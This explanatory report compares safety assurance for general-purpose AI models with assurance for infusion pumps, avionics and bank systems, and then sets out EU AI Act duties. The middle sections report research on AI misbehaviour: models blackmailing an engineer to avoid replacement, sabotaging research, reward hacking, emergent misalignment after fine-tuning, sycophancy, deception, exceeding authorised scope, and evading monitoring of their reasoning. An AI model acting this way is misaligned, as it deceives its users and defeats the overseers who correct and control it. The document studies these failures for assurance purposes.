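# Safety assurance for general-purpose AI compared with purpose-built systems in aviation, medical devices and finance

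## What safety assurance means for a purpose-built system and for a general-purpose model

Safety assurance is the work of producing enough evidence to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aircraft makers, medical device firms and banks have long done some version of this under regulatory oversight. They developed their methods for purpose-built systems, such as autopilots, infusion pumps and credit-scoring formulas, each of which is designed, tested and approved for one stated function. A general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, is an AI model trained to do many tasks and used in many different products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. When the developer finishes training such a model, nobody has yet fixed what it will be used for, so the evidence that it is safe for a particular use has to come later, often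 from someone other than the developer.

According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), people in AI use "safety" to cover a wide range of harms, while engineers of critical systems use it more narrowly for the harm a system may do to its environment. The engineers' sense is the useful one for comparing industries. Banks worry more about lost money and badly treated customers than about injuries, but they reason about those harms in much the same way.

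### The assurance chain, followed through an infusion pump

Safety assurance has eight linked steps: intended use, hazards, requirements, design, verification, validation, approval and monitoring. An infusion pump, which pushes fluid into a patient at a controlled rate, is simple enough to show all of them. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), a guidance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives manufacturers non-binding recommendations. Manufacturers keep their real requirements confidential, but Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) is a public substitute. It is a simulated specification for a pump that delivers narcotic painkillers and gives an extra dose when the patient presses a button.

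The manufacturer begins with the intended use, which is the purpose, users and conditions for which it offers the pump. The FDA wants this to cover the setting, the patients and the route by which fluid enters the body. Engineers of self-driving cars use a related term, operational design domain, for the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as road layout, speed limits and weather. The rest of the chain depends on this step. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give the example of one humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home it handles frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory it mostly endangers the technicians who service it, and the best protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

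A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. The FDA names four for infusion pumps: a delivery error (too much, too little, too late, or in the wrong place), the wrong substance, contamination, and injuries such as burns or air in the bloodstream. Analysts then look for causes, including broken parts, but many causes involve no broken part. If a nurse hangs the pump much higher than the patient, gravity can pull the drug in. If the alarm goes off too often for no reason, staff stop listening to it. The FDA notes that such hazards can exist even when the pump works to specification.

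Requirements turn a hazard into limits that engineers can design for and measure. Too much painkiller from the Kansas State pump can kill quickly, so the pump has to stay within 0.5 ml an hour of the continuous background flow that a physician prescribes, which is between 1 and 10 ml an hour. If the flow exceeds that tolerance for more than five minutes, or if the drug starts to run freely even for a moment, the pump sounds a high-priority alarm and drops to 1 ml an hour, which keeps the vein open. Too little painkiller triggers only a low-priority warning, since the expected harm is discomfort. This ranking suits a painkiller but would be badly wrong for a drug that was holding up the patient's blood pressure, so nobody can write good requirements for a pump before settling what it will be used for.

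The design then has to meet those requirements. Safety engineers try to keep the critical parts small and apart from everything else, so the Kansas State specification separates normal operation from fault detection. Safeguards also create new hazards, such as cutting off a drug at the wrong moment. The FDA expects the manufacturer to analyse these hazards too.

Verification checks a product against its requirements, while validation checks whether it serves its intended use. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, summarizes verification as "The system was built right", and the matching entry on validation has "The right system was built". To verify an infusion pump's accuracy, testers run it at its lowest, intermediate and highest flow rates, and through changes in temperature, pressure and thickness of fluid, and compare the results with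 explicit pass criteria. To validate the pump, they have representative users operate it under simulated or real clinical conditions. A pump can pass verification and still fail validation if it delivers precisely the dose entered but has a confusing keypad that leads nurses to enter the wrong one.

The manufacturer next submits its evidence for approval, and the FDA decides whether the new pump is as safe and effective as one already lawfully on the market. The agency recommends that the manufacturer present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Once the pump is on sale, the manufacturer must report any information suggesting that the pump may have contributed to a death or serious injury, along with malfunctions that could do so if they happened again. This monitoring sometimes reveals weaknesses in the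 earlier steps. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* counted 87 pump recalls from 2005 through 2009, and the agency concluded from recalls and injury reports that better verification and validation could have prevented many of the injuries.

Testing a system such as the pump for a very long time is not a practical substitute for this process when failures must be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, show why with an example from aviation. Catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years. Even with a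 thousand copies running side by side, it would take over a century.

Bloomfield and Rushby show that if careful analysis and verification have already made the assessor 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure support an expectation of about 10*n* more failure-free hours. With few aircraft flying in the first year of service, the assessor might need confidence over only 100,000 hours, which 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would support. Experience from that year then supports confidence in the next. So testing can be enough in practice, but only because engineers already have good reasons to think that the design is sound.

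### From a model to a deployed system

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems.

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. To make it useful, a firm writes standing instructions, connects data sources and perhaps tools, adds filters, and builds a user interface. The deployed system is the model, these additions and the users, all operating together. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act calls for a clear distinction between models and systems. Commission guidance treats an interface as a component of a system, so an AI agent will typically count as a system containing a model. The boundary is still disputed. *Defining AI Models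 and AI Systems* (2026) finds that the older terms in existing definitions fit modern language models poorly. This is a problem because the law gives the makers of models and the makers of systems different duties.

To illustrate the distinction, suppose a hospital group discharges 200,000 patients a year. Each patient goes home with written instructions on which medicines to take, how much, when, and which old ones to stop. A general-purpose model drafts these instructions from the patient's record, and a nurse checks each draft before the patient receives it. Nurses would check about 550 drafts a day. If one draft in a thousand contained a dangerous error, they would have to catch 200 such drafts a year.

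Each sheet of instructions involves three roles. The developer trained the model, the product maker built the drafting tool on top of it and put the tool on the market, and the deployer, here the hospital group, uses the tool. One organisation can hold more than one role. For example, the developer may sell a finished tool itself, or the hospital's own programmers may build one. Legal terms do not match these roles exactly. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a "provider" may be a body that develops a model or one that develops a system, so the word can cover both the developer and the product maker.

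### What is missing when the model arrives

When the hospital's supplier first gets access to the model, most of the steps in the assurance chain are missing. The model has no specific intended use, as the pump did. Its developer may describe what it is good at and forbid certain uses, but did not design it for discharge instructions, for these patients or for a nurse at the end of a shift.

The developer cannot list the hazards of a use that has not been specified, but it does study other dangers. McDermid and colleagues call this work "upstream" safety, in contrast to the "downstream" safety that engineers judge in context. Their example is an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which dealt with a model's ability to acquire resources and run copies of itself, help develop biological threats, automate cyberattacks and speed up AI research. These dangers are serious, but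 they do not include the hazards of a particular medical use, such as a doubled dose of blood thinner or a discontinued drug that reappears on a patient's medication list.

General-purpose models also lack precise requirements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts classical engineering, which starts from precise specifications, with models that developers train on a simple objective such as predicting the next fragment of text. People find out what such a model can do after training it. Developers do write general rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, but a rule about protecting privacy does not specify how a draft should handle two drugs that interact. University of Minnesota researchers wrote of a painkiller pump that "absent such requirements, the assurance case cannot be made."

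A general-purpose model has a design, but not in a form that helps much with assurance. Classical assurance depends on near-complete understanding of the critical parts. Bloomfield and Rushby consider that infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at behaviour by experiment and the inner workings stay opaque. They also describe a check called innocuity, in which engineers must show that any part of a product that does not derive from its requirements cannot do unacceptable harm. Usually that part is a software library, installed whole although the product needs only a few of its functions. A general-purpose model is an extreme case. A hospital that wants one narrow skill also gets a model that can write code, argue about politics and suggest a different treatment.

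Without requirements, there is little to verify the model against. The developer's test scores are evidence about the model, but they do not show that it meets a specification for discharge instructions. In the standard definition that NIST (the US standards institute) reproduces, validation concerns "a specific intended use or application". The model has none at delivery, so it cannot have been validated by then.

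Approving the model alone would therefore provide little assurance about the hospital's use of it. Monitoring is also harder because, as Lee and colleagues note, a supplier may update a model outside the control of the organisation that relies on it. The hospital cannot assume that next month's drafts will come from the model it tested.

Engineers have always used components whose makers did not know the final product, but doing so has never been easy. The car industry has a procedure for analysing a "safety element out of context", and McDermid and colleagues recall applying it to an electric motor that might drive one wheel, each wheel or a whole axle. Covering those few arrangements proved more complex than analysing one actual design. A motor also comes with a specification, whereas the list of possible arrangements for a general-purpose model has no obvious end. This is already a practical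 problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, report such models in clinical chat assistants and in systems that explain an autonomous car's decisions as it drives.

The product maker and the hospital can close much of the gap by stating the use, listing its hazards, writing requirements and validating the finished tool on the hospital's own wards. They cannot supply the missing understanding of the model itself, so assurance depends much more on testing. By Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, if there is no other evidence, 10,000 drafts without a serious error give only even odds that the next 10,000, about 18 days' worth for the hospital group, will also have none.

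### Six questions for comparing the sectors

Aviation, medical devices and banking each built their rules around systems whose use was known, and they differ in how much room those rules leave for a model whose use was not. Six questions bring out the differences:

1. What does the regulator approve: a whole product, a component, or a firm's way of working?
2. Who sets the acceptable risk, and do they set it as a number?
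3. What evidence does the sector require, and does more potential harm mean more evidence?
4. Who checks that evidence independently of the people who built the system?
5. How does the sector handle changes after approval, including changes that a supplier makes?
6. Where does a general-purpose model stand under the current rules?

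## Why a general-purpose model may lack the safety properties a use needs

A product maker has to meet the requirements it writes for its tool with a model that another firm trained before those requirements existed. The resulting gaps come from how the developer trains the model, what the product maker does to it afterwards, and the setting in which it runs. The developer can repair some gaps, but only the hospital, airline or bank can repair others.

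### No stated function, so no complete list of hazards

Software engineers faced a version of this problem long before large language models. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who helped found the discipline of system safety, called it the "curse of flexibility". Software has no physical limit comparable to the strength of steel in a bridge, so programmers can keep adding functions and patches until the people responsible for the design no longer understand it. In Leveson's view, the worst problems arise when people can no longer say what a program is for, or even what it must never do.

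In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a policy brief responding to the International AI Safety Report, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology calls generative AI "the epitome of the curse of flexibility". He had already applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where he warned that developers of high-stakes systems often have no principled way to decide on safety requirements. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) connects the curse to the decision to build language models as generalists.

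The problem is worse when a model's developers are far removed from the setting where it is used. Dobbe argues that most serious software problems involve outsourced development, because outsourcing separates the programmers from the people who know the work and the people whom errors will hurt. A hospital that buys a drafting tool built on another company's model is separated from that model's developers by the tool's vendor.

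In the discharge instructions example, the hospital's pharmacist can write a good requirement, such as "the sheet must never list a stopped drug as current", and testers can check drafts against it. For an infusion pump, an engineer could also trace a requirement to the lines of code that reduce the flow when the alarm sounds. Nobody can yet identify the part of a language model that keeps stopped drugs off a list, so engineers cannot trace the pharmacist's requirement into the model.

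An analyst has no way of knowing when a list of a language model's hazards is complete. A program that fills in a template can leave a field empty or enter the wrong drug. A language model can also add advice that nobody asked for, such as telling a patient to skip the blood thinner if bruises appear. An analyst might anticipate that error but could still miss others.

Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler models would serve many safety-critical uses better. Dobbe argues from the history of software and reports no new measurements of AI systems, so the brief supports caution but does not prove that any particular product is unsafe. Dobbe also accepts that a well-designed system can tolerate an unreliable part. Aviation weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flights remain safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

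### Most safety training comes after the broad training

Developers train a model in stages, and most safety work comes after the first. Each stage can fix some faults but leaves others unchanged.

During broad training, the model acquires most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. A model trained on pharmacology textbooks, for example, can usually tell a blood thinner from a diabetes drug. But the collection also contains outdated dosing advice, confidently worded forum posts and novels about murderous computers, and learning to predict all of it does not particularly train the model to favour the textbooks.

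Post-training often starts with examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Examples teach a format, a tone or a refusal efficiently, but they cover only the situations that somebody thought of, and the model can learn different lessons from the same set. If a developer includes a thousand conversations in which the assistant declines to recommend a dose to a stranger, the model might learn to be careful when it lacks the patient's record, or it might learn to avoid mentioning doses. The two lessons produce much the same behaviour in a public chatbot, but in the discharge tool, a model that had learned the second would leave out the information the patient most needs.

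In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of written principles before training them on the usual examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could still end up with different values, depending on which principles the documents discussed. A product maker therefore could not predict a model's behaviour from the examples alone, even if the developer published all of them.

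Developers also have people or other models judge competing answers, then train the model to produce more of the kind the judges prefer. This feedback can improve qualities that are hard to specify, such as tact, but it cannot correct errors that the judges miss. For example, a judge without access to the patient's record may prefer a fluent list of medicines to a clumsy one, even though the fluent list omits the insulin.

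Feedback can also reward the wrong quality. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made the chatbot flatter users excessively and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became apparent only when users reported it. Goodfire concludes that OpenAI had little insight into what its training was changing, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells tools for studying the inside of models.

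Developers write principles to cover cases that examples and feedback miss. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec are two such documents. A developer can train a model on the document or use it to grade and rewrite answers. Principles can settle questions that nobody anticipated, but they are too general to replace a hospital's own requirements.

Finally, the developer or the product maker can add filters that block some of the model's inputs and outputs. A filter can catch recognisably dangerous text, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, even when training has failed to prevent it. Unless the filter can check the patient's record, a wrong dose is harder to catch because it looks like a right one. Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail in different situations. If the developer used chatbot conversations to build both the training set and the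 filter, the trained model and the filter may miss the same error in a medical form.

Dobbe objects to developers taking the broadly trained model as given and adding corrections. An engineer would start from the use and derive requirements for each component. The criticism is fair, although developers have begun to do some of the safety work earlier. Li and colleagues trained on their documents after the broad training and before the examples, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions changes to the mix of data used in broad training. These changes may produce better-behaved models, but the developer still does not know how a particular hospital will use the model.

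### What carries over to a new setting

A developer cannot train a model on every situation the model will meet, so the developer relies on good behaviour generalising from the training situations to new ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of when this worked at one company and when it did not.

Kutasov and colleagues studied a problem that first appeared in the Claude 4 models. Anthropic had placed these models and other companies' models in fictional dilemmas in which they acted as agents with tools such as email. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models sometimes resorted to blackmail. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in the safety training, which consisted very largely of ordinary chat. That training had been enough for chatbots, but it did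 not reliably carry over to agents with tools.

They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant faced dilemmas like those in the tests and always declined to misbehave. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers in which the assistant did the right thing and explained its ethical reasons. Training on those brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind brought it to about 1%.

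A good test score is weak evidence for safety assurance if the model was trained on close copies of the test scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this sort of training, scored near zero on blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The training had made the test less able to detect the remaining misbehaviour.

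Training data that looked less like the test worked better. In one dataset, a human user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, so the model never had to choose whether to misbehave. About 3 million tokens (fragments of text) of this material worked as well as some 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better in the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and the rate rose to 19% when they skipped this step.

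In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desired behaviour. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises also helped a little, although the model had no use for them there.

These results are encouraging because they show that a developer can improve a model's conduct in situations far from the training examples. However, they come from one company's models and a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests do not detect. They also do not fully understand why several of their methods work, which makes it harder for them to predict what the same training would do in a new setting. They ran most of the experiments on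 Claude's Sonnet and Haiku models, and have no systematic evidence that the methods will work as well on more capable models.

A hospital can learn only a limited amount from these experiments. Evidence from chat conversations is a poor guide to how a tool that can open records and send messages will behave. Anthropic was also trying to generalise good conduct rather than accuracy, and a model that behaves well in a hospital could still confuse two drugs with similar names.

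### Fine-tuning can weaken what the developer added

Product makers often fine-tune a model on their own data to teach it a house style or a specialist vocabulary. This changes the weights that the developer's safety training adjusted, sometimes with unintended results.

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less safe. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model on ordinary instruction-following data, then gave them 330 harmful requests. With one widely used dataset, the share of harmful answers rose from about 5% to over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to about 16% for the Llama 2 model. The finding still matters, but both models are long obsolete, so these percentages don't show how a current model would behave.

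In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared in a control experiment where the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, so the apparent deceit seems to have mattered more than the code.

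Edward Turner and colleagues later produced similar effects by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and saw misaligned answers up to 40% of the time (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025).

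The effect can also arise during a developer's own training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming exercises by passing the automatic checks without solving the problem. They report that the model went on to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Ordinary chat-based safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, much as the Claude 4 models had.

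A hospital that fine-tuned a model on its past discharge sheets would be in the situation Qi and colleagues studied. The data would be well meant, but the model might become more likely to answer harmful requests. That may not matter much in a tool that only nurses use. Past sheets will also contain some wrong doses. It is unclear whether occasional honest mistakes could cause anything like the broader effect Betley and Turner found, since both used datasets full of bad examples. The developer's published test results describe the model before fine-tuning, so the product maker needs its own results for the fine-tuned model.

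### Which properties belong to the model

Even if a developer's training carried over perfectly to a new use and nobody fine-tuned the model, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to calling it safe. In *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024), they argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on context the model lacks. The same persuasive email could serve a marketing campaign or a phishing attack, and the malicious part may be a link that somebody adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put many of the defences where that context is available, such as in software that scans incoming email.

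CIP's *The AI Safety Paradox* makes the same point with the example of a bank teller who follows every rule while processing one step of a larger fraud. It adds that a demonstration of a chatbot refusing to write malicious code can mislead software developers into leaving out their own security controls. This is plausible, and a bank that relied on the model's refusals to stop fraud would be making the same mistake.

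The case of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, supports the argument. Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that one of the same software faults existed in an earlier machine, the Therac-20. The fault had injured nobody there because separate hardware prevented an overdose. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, so the fault became lethal.

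A component can work perfectly and still do harm. Dobbe gives the example of accurate face recognition used by someone who wants to persecute a minority. In a hospital, a model might copy a medication list accurately when the list itself is out of date because the family doctor stopped one of the drugs the week before. The developer could not have prevented that error by training the model differently.

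Some hazards, however, come from the model itself. If two models run in the same discharge tool, with the same records and nurses, and one invents allergies twice as often as the other, the difference must come from the model. The readiness to blackmail that Anthropic found is another example, since it could cause trouble in any product that gave the model access to email.

Dangerous abilities are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. OpenAI says in its overview that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Whether this does harm still depends on the use, because a defender can look for the same flaws to fix them. But filters and monitoring protect the public only while the model stays behind them, and anyone who obtained the weights could run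 it without either.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test of a model in isolation can show that it is safe for a particular use. Such a test can still show that the model is unsafe for many uses, just as an inspector can reject a cracked bolt without knowing which machine it was for.

### What a developer's release tests cover

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing. It had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also faulted how it reported its work to the user. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the company saw what it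 considered high levels of deception, and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking back.

These faults were recognisably serious even without knowledge of hospitals. A discharge tool that altered a patient's record when a nurse had asked only for a draft, and did not report the change, would bypass the nurse's check. The same fault could be just as damaging in a bank's payment system or an airline's maintenance records. Release tests are therefore of some use to every deployer, although the deployer has to take a good deal on trust. In this case, the company's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

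OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra, published earlier that month, illustrates what such tests include. OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. Other tests covered unauthorised transactions, data loss, requests for help with violence or fraud, and conduct with users under 18. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own Codex tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

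The overview also reported that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

A hospital cannot convert any of this into an error rate for discharge instructions. "Half as many flags" compares the model with an older one on software tasks, and even a very low number of flags would not show how often the model gets a dose wrong. OpenAI also uses HealthBench, a test of 5,000 simulated health conversations that graders score against criteria written by physicians. This test is closer to the hospital's concerns, but advising someone in a conversation is a different task from reconciling two medication lists in a patient's record.

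A deployer cannot assume that a supplier's next version will keep the strengths of the last. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but the planned update fell short in this respect.

### The case that a general model can be safer

A purpose-built system is not necessarily safer. Infusion pumps had a stated purpose, yet manufacturers recalled them 87 times in five years. Defenders of general-purpose models can point to three advantages that would be hard to match in a small, specialised product.

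One advantage of a general-purpose model is its broad competence, which makes its hazards hard to list but can help it handle cases nobody foresaw. A specialised program handles the cases its designers foresaw, and may handle an unusual one badly without any sign of trouble. Suppose a patient goes home with a feeding tube. A template for discharge instructions might print "swallow the tablet whole with food" because nobody had added a rule for feeding tubes. A general-purpose model has probably learned something about feeding tubes in training, and may draft a suitable instruction or alert the nurse.

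Wide use is another advantage, because it exposes rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten million drafts would appear about once in 50 years at a hospital group producing 200,000 drafts a year, but about once a day in a service handling ten million similar requests daily. This works best for faults that users recognise, such as ChatGPT's flattery. A patient who receives a plausible but wrong dose may never know to report it.

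Developers can also afford work that a hospital or a small supplier cannot, and everyone who uses their models can benefit. Anthropic applied the lessons from its blackmail experiments to every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. But a central change can spread a new fault just as quickly, as the flattery update did. Hospitals with different specialised products would be unlikely to suffer the same fault on the same day.

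Neither Dobbe's preference for simpler models nor the case for general ones settles which kind makes fewer dangerous errors, and the answer may differ from one task to the next. For discharge instructions, the hospital could give a general-purpose model and a specialised program the same records, have pharmacists mark the drafts without knowing which system produced them, and compare the dangerous errors. If the general-purpose model made fewer, as it might well, the hospital would have good evidence for choosing it over the specialised program, but would still have to decide whether its remaining errors were few enough for the nurses to catch.

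## Who answers for safety: the developer, the product maker and the deployer

Suppose the hospital group picks the general-purpose model, and a few months later a discharge sheet tells a patient to take twice the correct dose of a blood thinner. The nurse misses the error, and the patient comes back with internal bleeding. The hospital knew its patients, its records and how rushed its nurses were, but it could not inspect the model. The developer could test, retrain or withdraw the model but knew nothing about the ward, and the supplier of the drafting tool had partial knowledge of both the model and the hospital.

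Sector regulators face a similar mismatch. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in its 2023 briefing *Mission critical* that these regulators often struggle to influence developers further up the supply chain.

Some laws require a firm to do certain work in advance, such as testing or keeping records. Others determine who pays after someone is harmed. A firm can comply fully with the first kind and still have to pay under the second.

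### What a developer has to tell its customers

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give those firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, though the developer may still protect its trade secrets. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, its power to enforce the duty with fines began a year later, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

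The developer must give this information to anyone who builds a system with its model. The supplier of the discharge tool can therefore ask for it, but a hospital that merely uses the tool has no right to it under Article 53. Even the supplier may not learn much, because a developer could truthfully report that its model sometimes invents facts without saying how often it doubles a dose.

Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide this documentation unless the model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category, which covers the most capable models. A supplier that uses a small open model may therefore get less documentation, although its engineers can run their own tests on the weights.

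### How a bank can become a "provider" by accident

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on the provider of a high-risk system. A system can be high-risk because it is a medical device or another regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. Whether the discharge tool is high-risk would depend largely on medical device law, so a bank is a simpler example.

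A bank might buy a general office assistant to summarise documents, and a lending manager might then start using it to score mortgage applicants. Under *Article 25* of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The manager's new use meets the third condition, so the bank may have a provider's duties before its compliance department knows about the change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the intended purpose and risk category of general-purpose systems can be particularly hard to identify.

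The seller of the office assistant is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the bank take over as provider. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 specified that this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the bank targeted access for testing and validation. This is close to what a deployer would need to produce its own safety evidence.

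The seller can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A firm that has forbidden a use should not have to support it, but the exception also gives sellers an incentive to forbid high-risk uses on paper, even if they expect some customers to go ahead. A bank that ignored the ban would have all the duties of a provider and no right to the seller's help.

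The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make such a ban harder to rely on. If a seller presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a seller whose advertising promoted it. In the mortgage example, the office assistant might then have been high-risk from the start, with the seller as its provider and the bank as an ordinary deployer.

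In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper interprets the draft as leaving most of the burden on the organisation that directs a high-risk use. It also interprets the draft as creating a presumption against developers who market their products for everything, and notes that many of them advertise uses such as recruitment. The draft is not binding, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. For now, a bank and its supplier could each reasonably believe that the other is the provider.

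A product maker that builds a credit-scoring tool on someone else's model is in a clearer position because it is the provider from the start. Article 25 requires it to have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information, technical access and other help it needs. The article sets no minimum for that help, and the EU's AI Office may publish only voluntary template contract terms. A small software firm will probably have to accept whatever a large developer offers. The requirement also covers general-purpose models under open-source licences, though it is hard to see who would sign an agreement for a model that anyone can download.

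Fine-tuning also raises the question of who is responsible for the changed model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under Commission guidance from July 2025, a firm that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only in some cases. The guidance suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. A hospital fine-tuning a model on old discharge sheets would use a tiny fraction of that. Yet Betley and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour by fine-tuning on only 6,000 examples, so computing power is a poor guide to whether a change has made a model less safe.

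### What remains for the deployer

Deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties under *Article 26*. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

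If the discharge tool were high-risk, these duties would require the hospital to take specific steps after the double dose, but they would do less to prevent it. Article 26 does not expressly require deployers to test a system on their own cases before using it, and the instructions come from a provider who may never have seen the hospital's records. A hospital could appoint a well-trained nurse to check the drafts, as the article requires, without measuring how many errors nurses catch.

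These rules do not apply yet. In the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Developers of new general-purpose models must inform product makers | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission can enforce developers' duties | 2 August 2026 |
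| The new Product Liability Directive covers products first sold or put into service from this date | 9 December 2026 |
| Developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply | 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26 apply to listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 25 and 26 apply to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

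A high-risk system on the market before the new requirements apply to it can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as its design does not change significantly.

The Act also treats the three sectors differently. Most of it will not apply directly to AI in aircraft, but the Commission must take its requirements into account when writing aviation rules. For medical devices, the Act applies alongside existing law, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Commission can limit requirements where device law already gives equal protection. Banks that deploy high-risk systems can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

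### Who pays for an injury in the EU

The patient with internal bleeding will care more about who pays compensation than about who was the provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, even if nobody was careless. Its preamble, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, includes software accessed through the cloud and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

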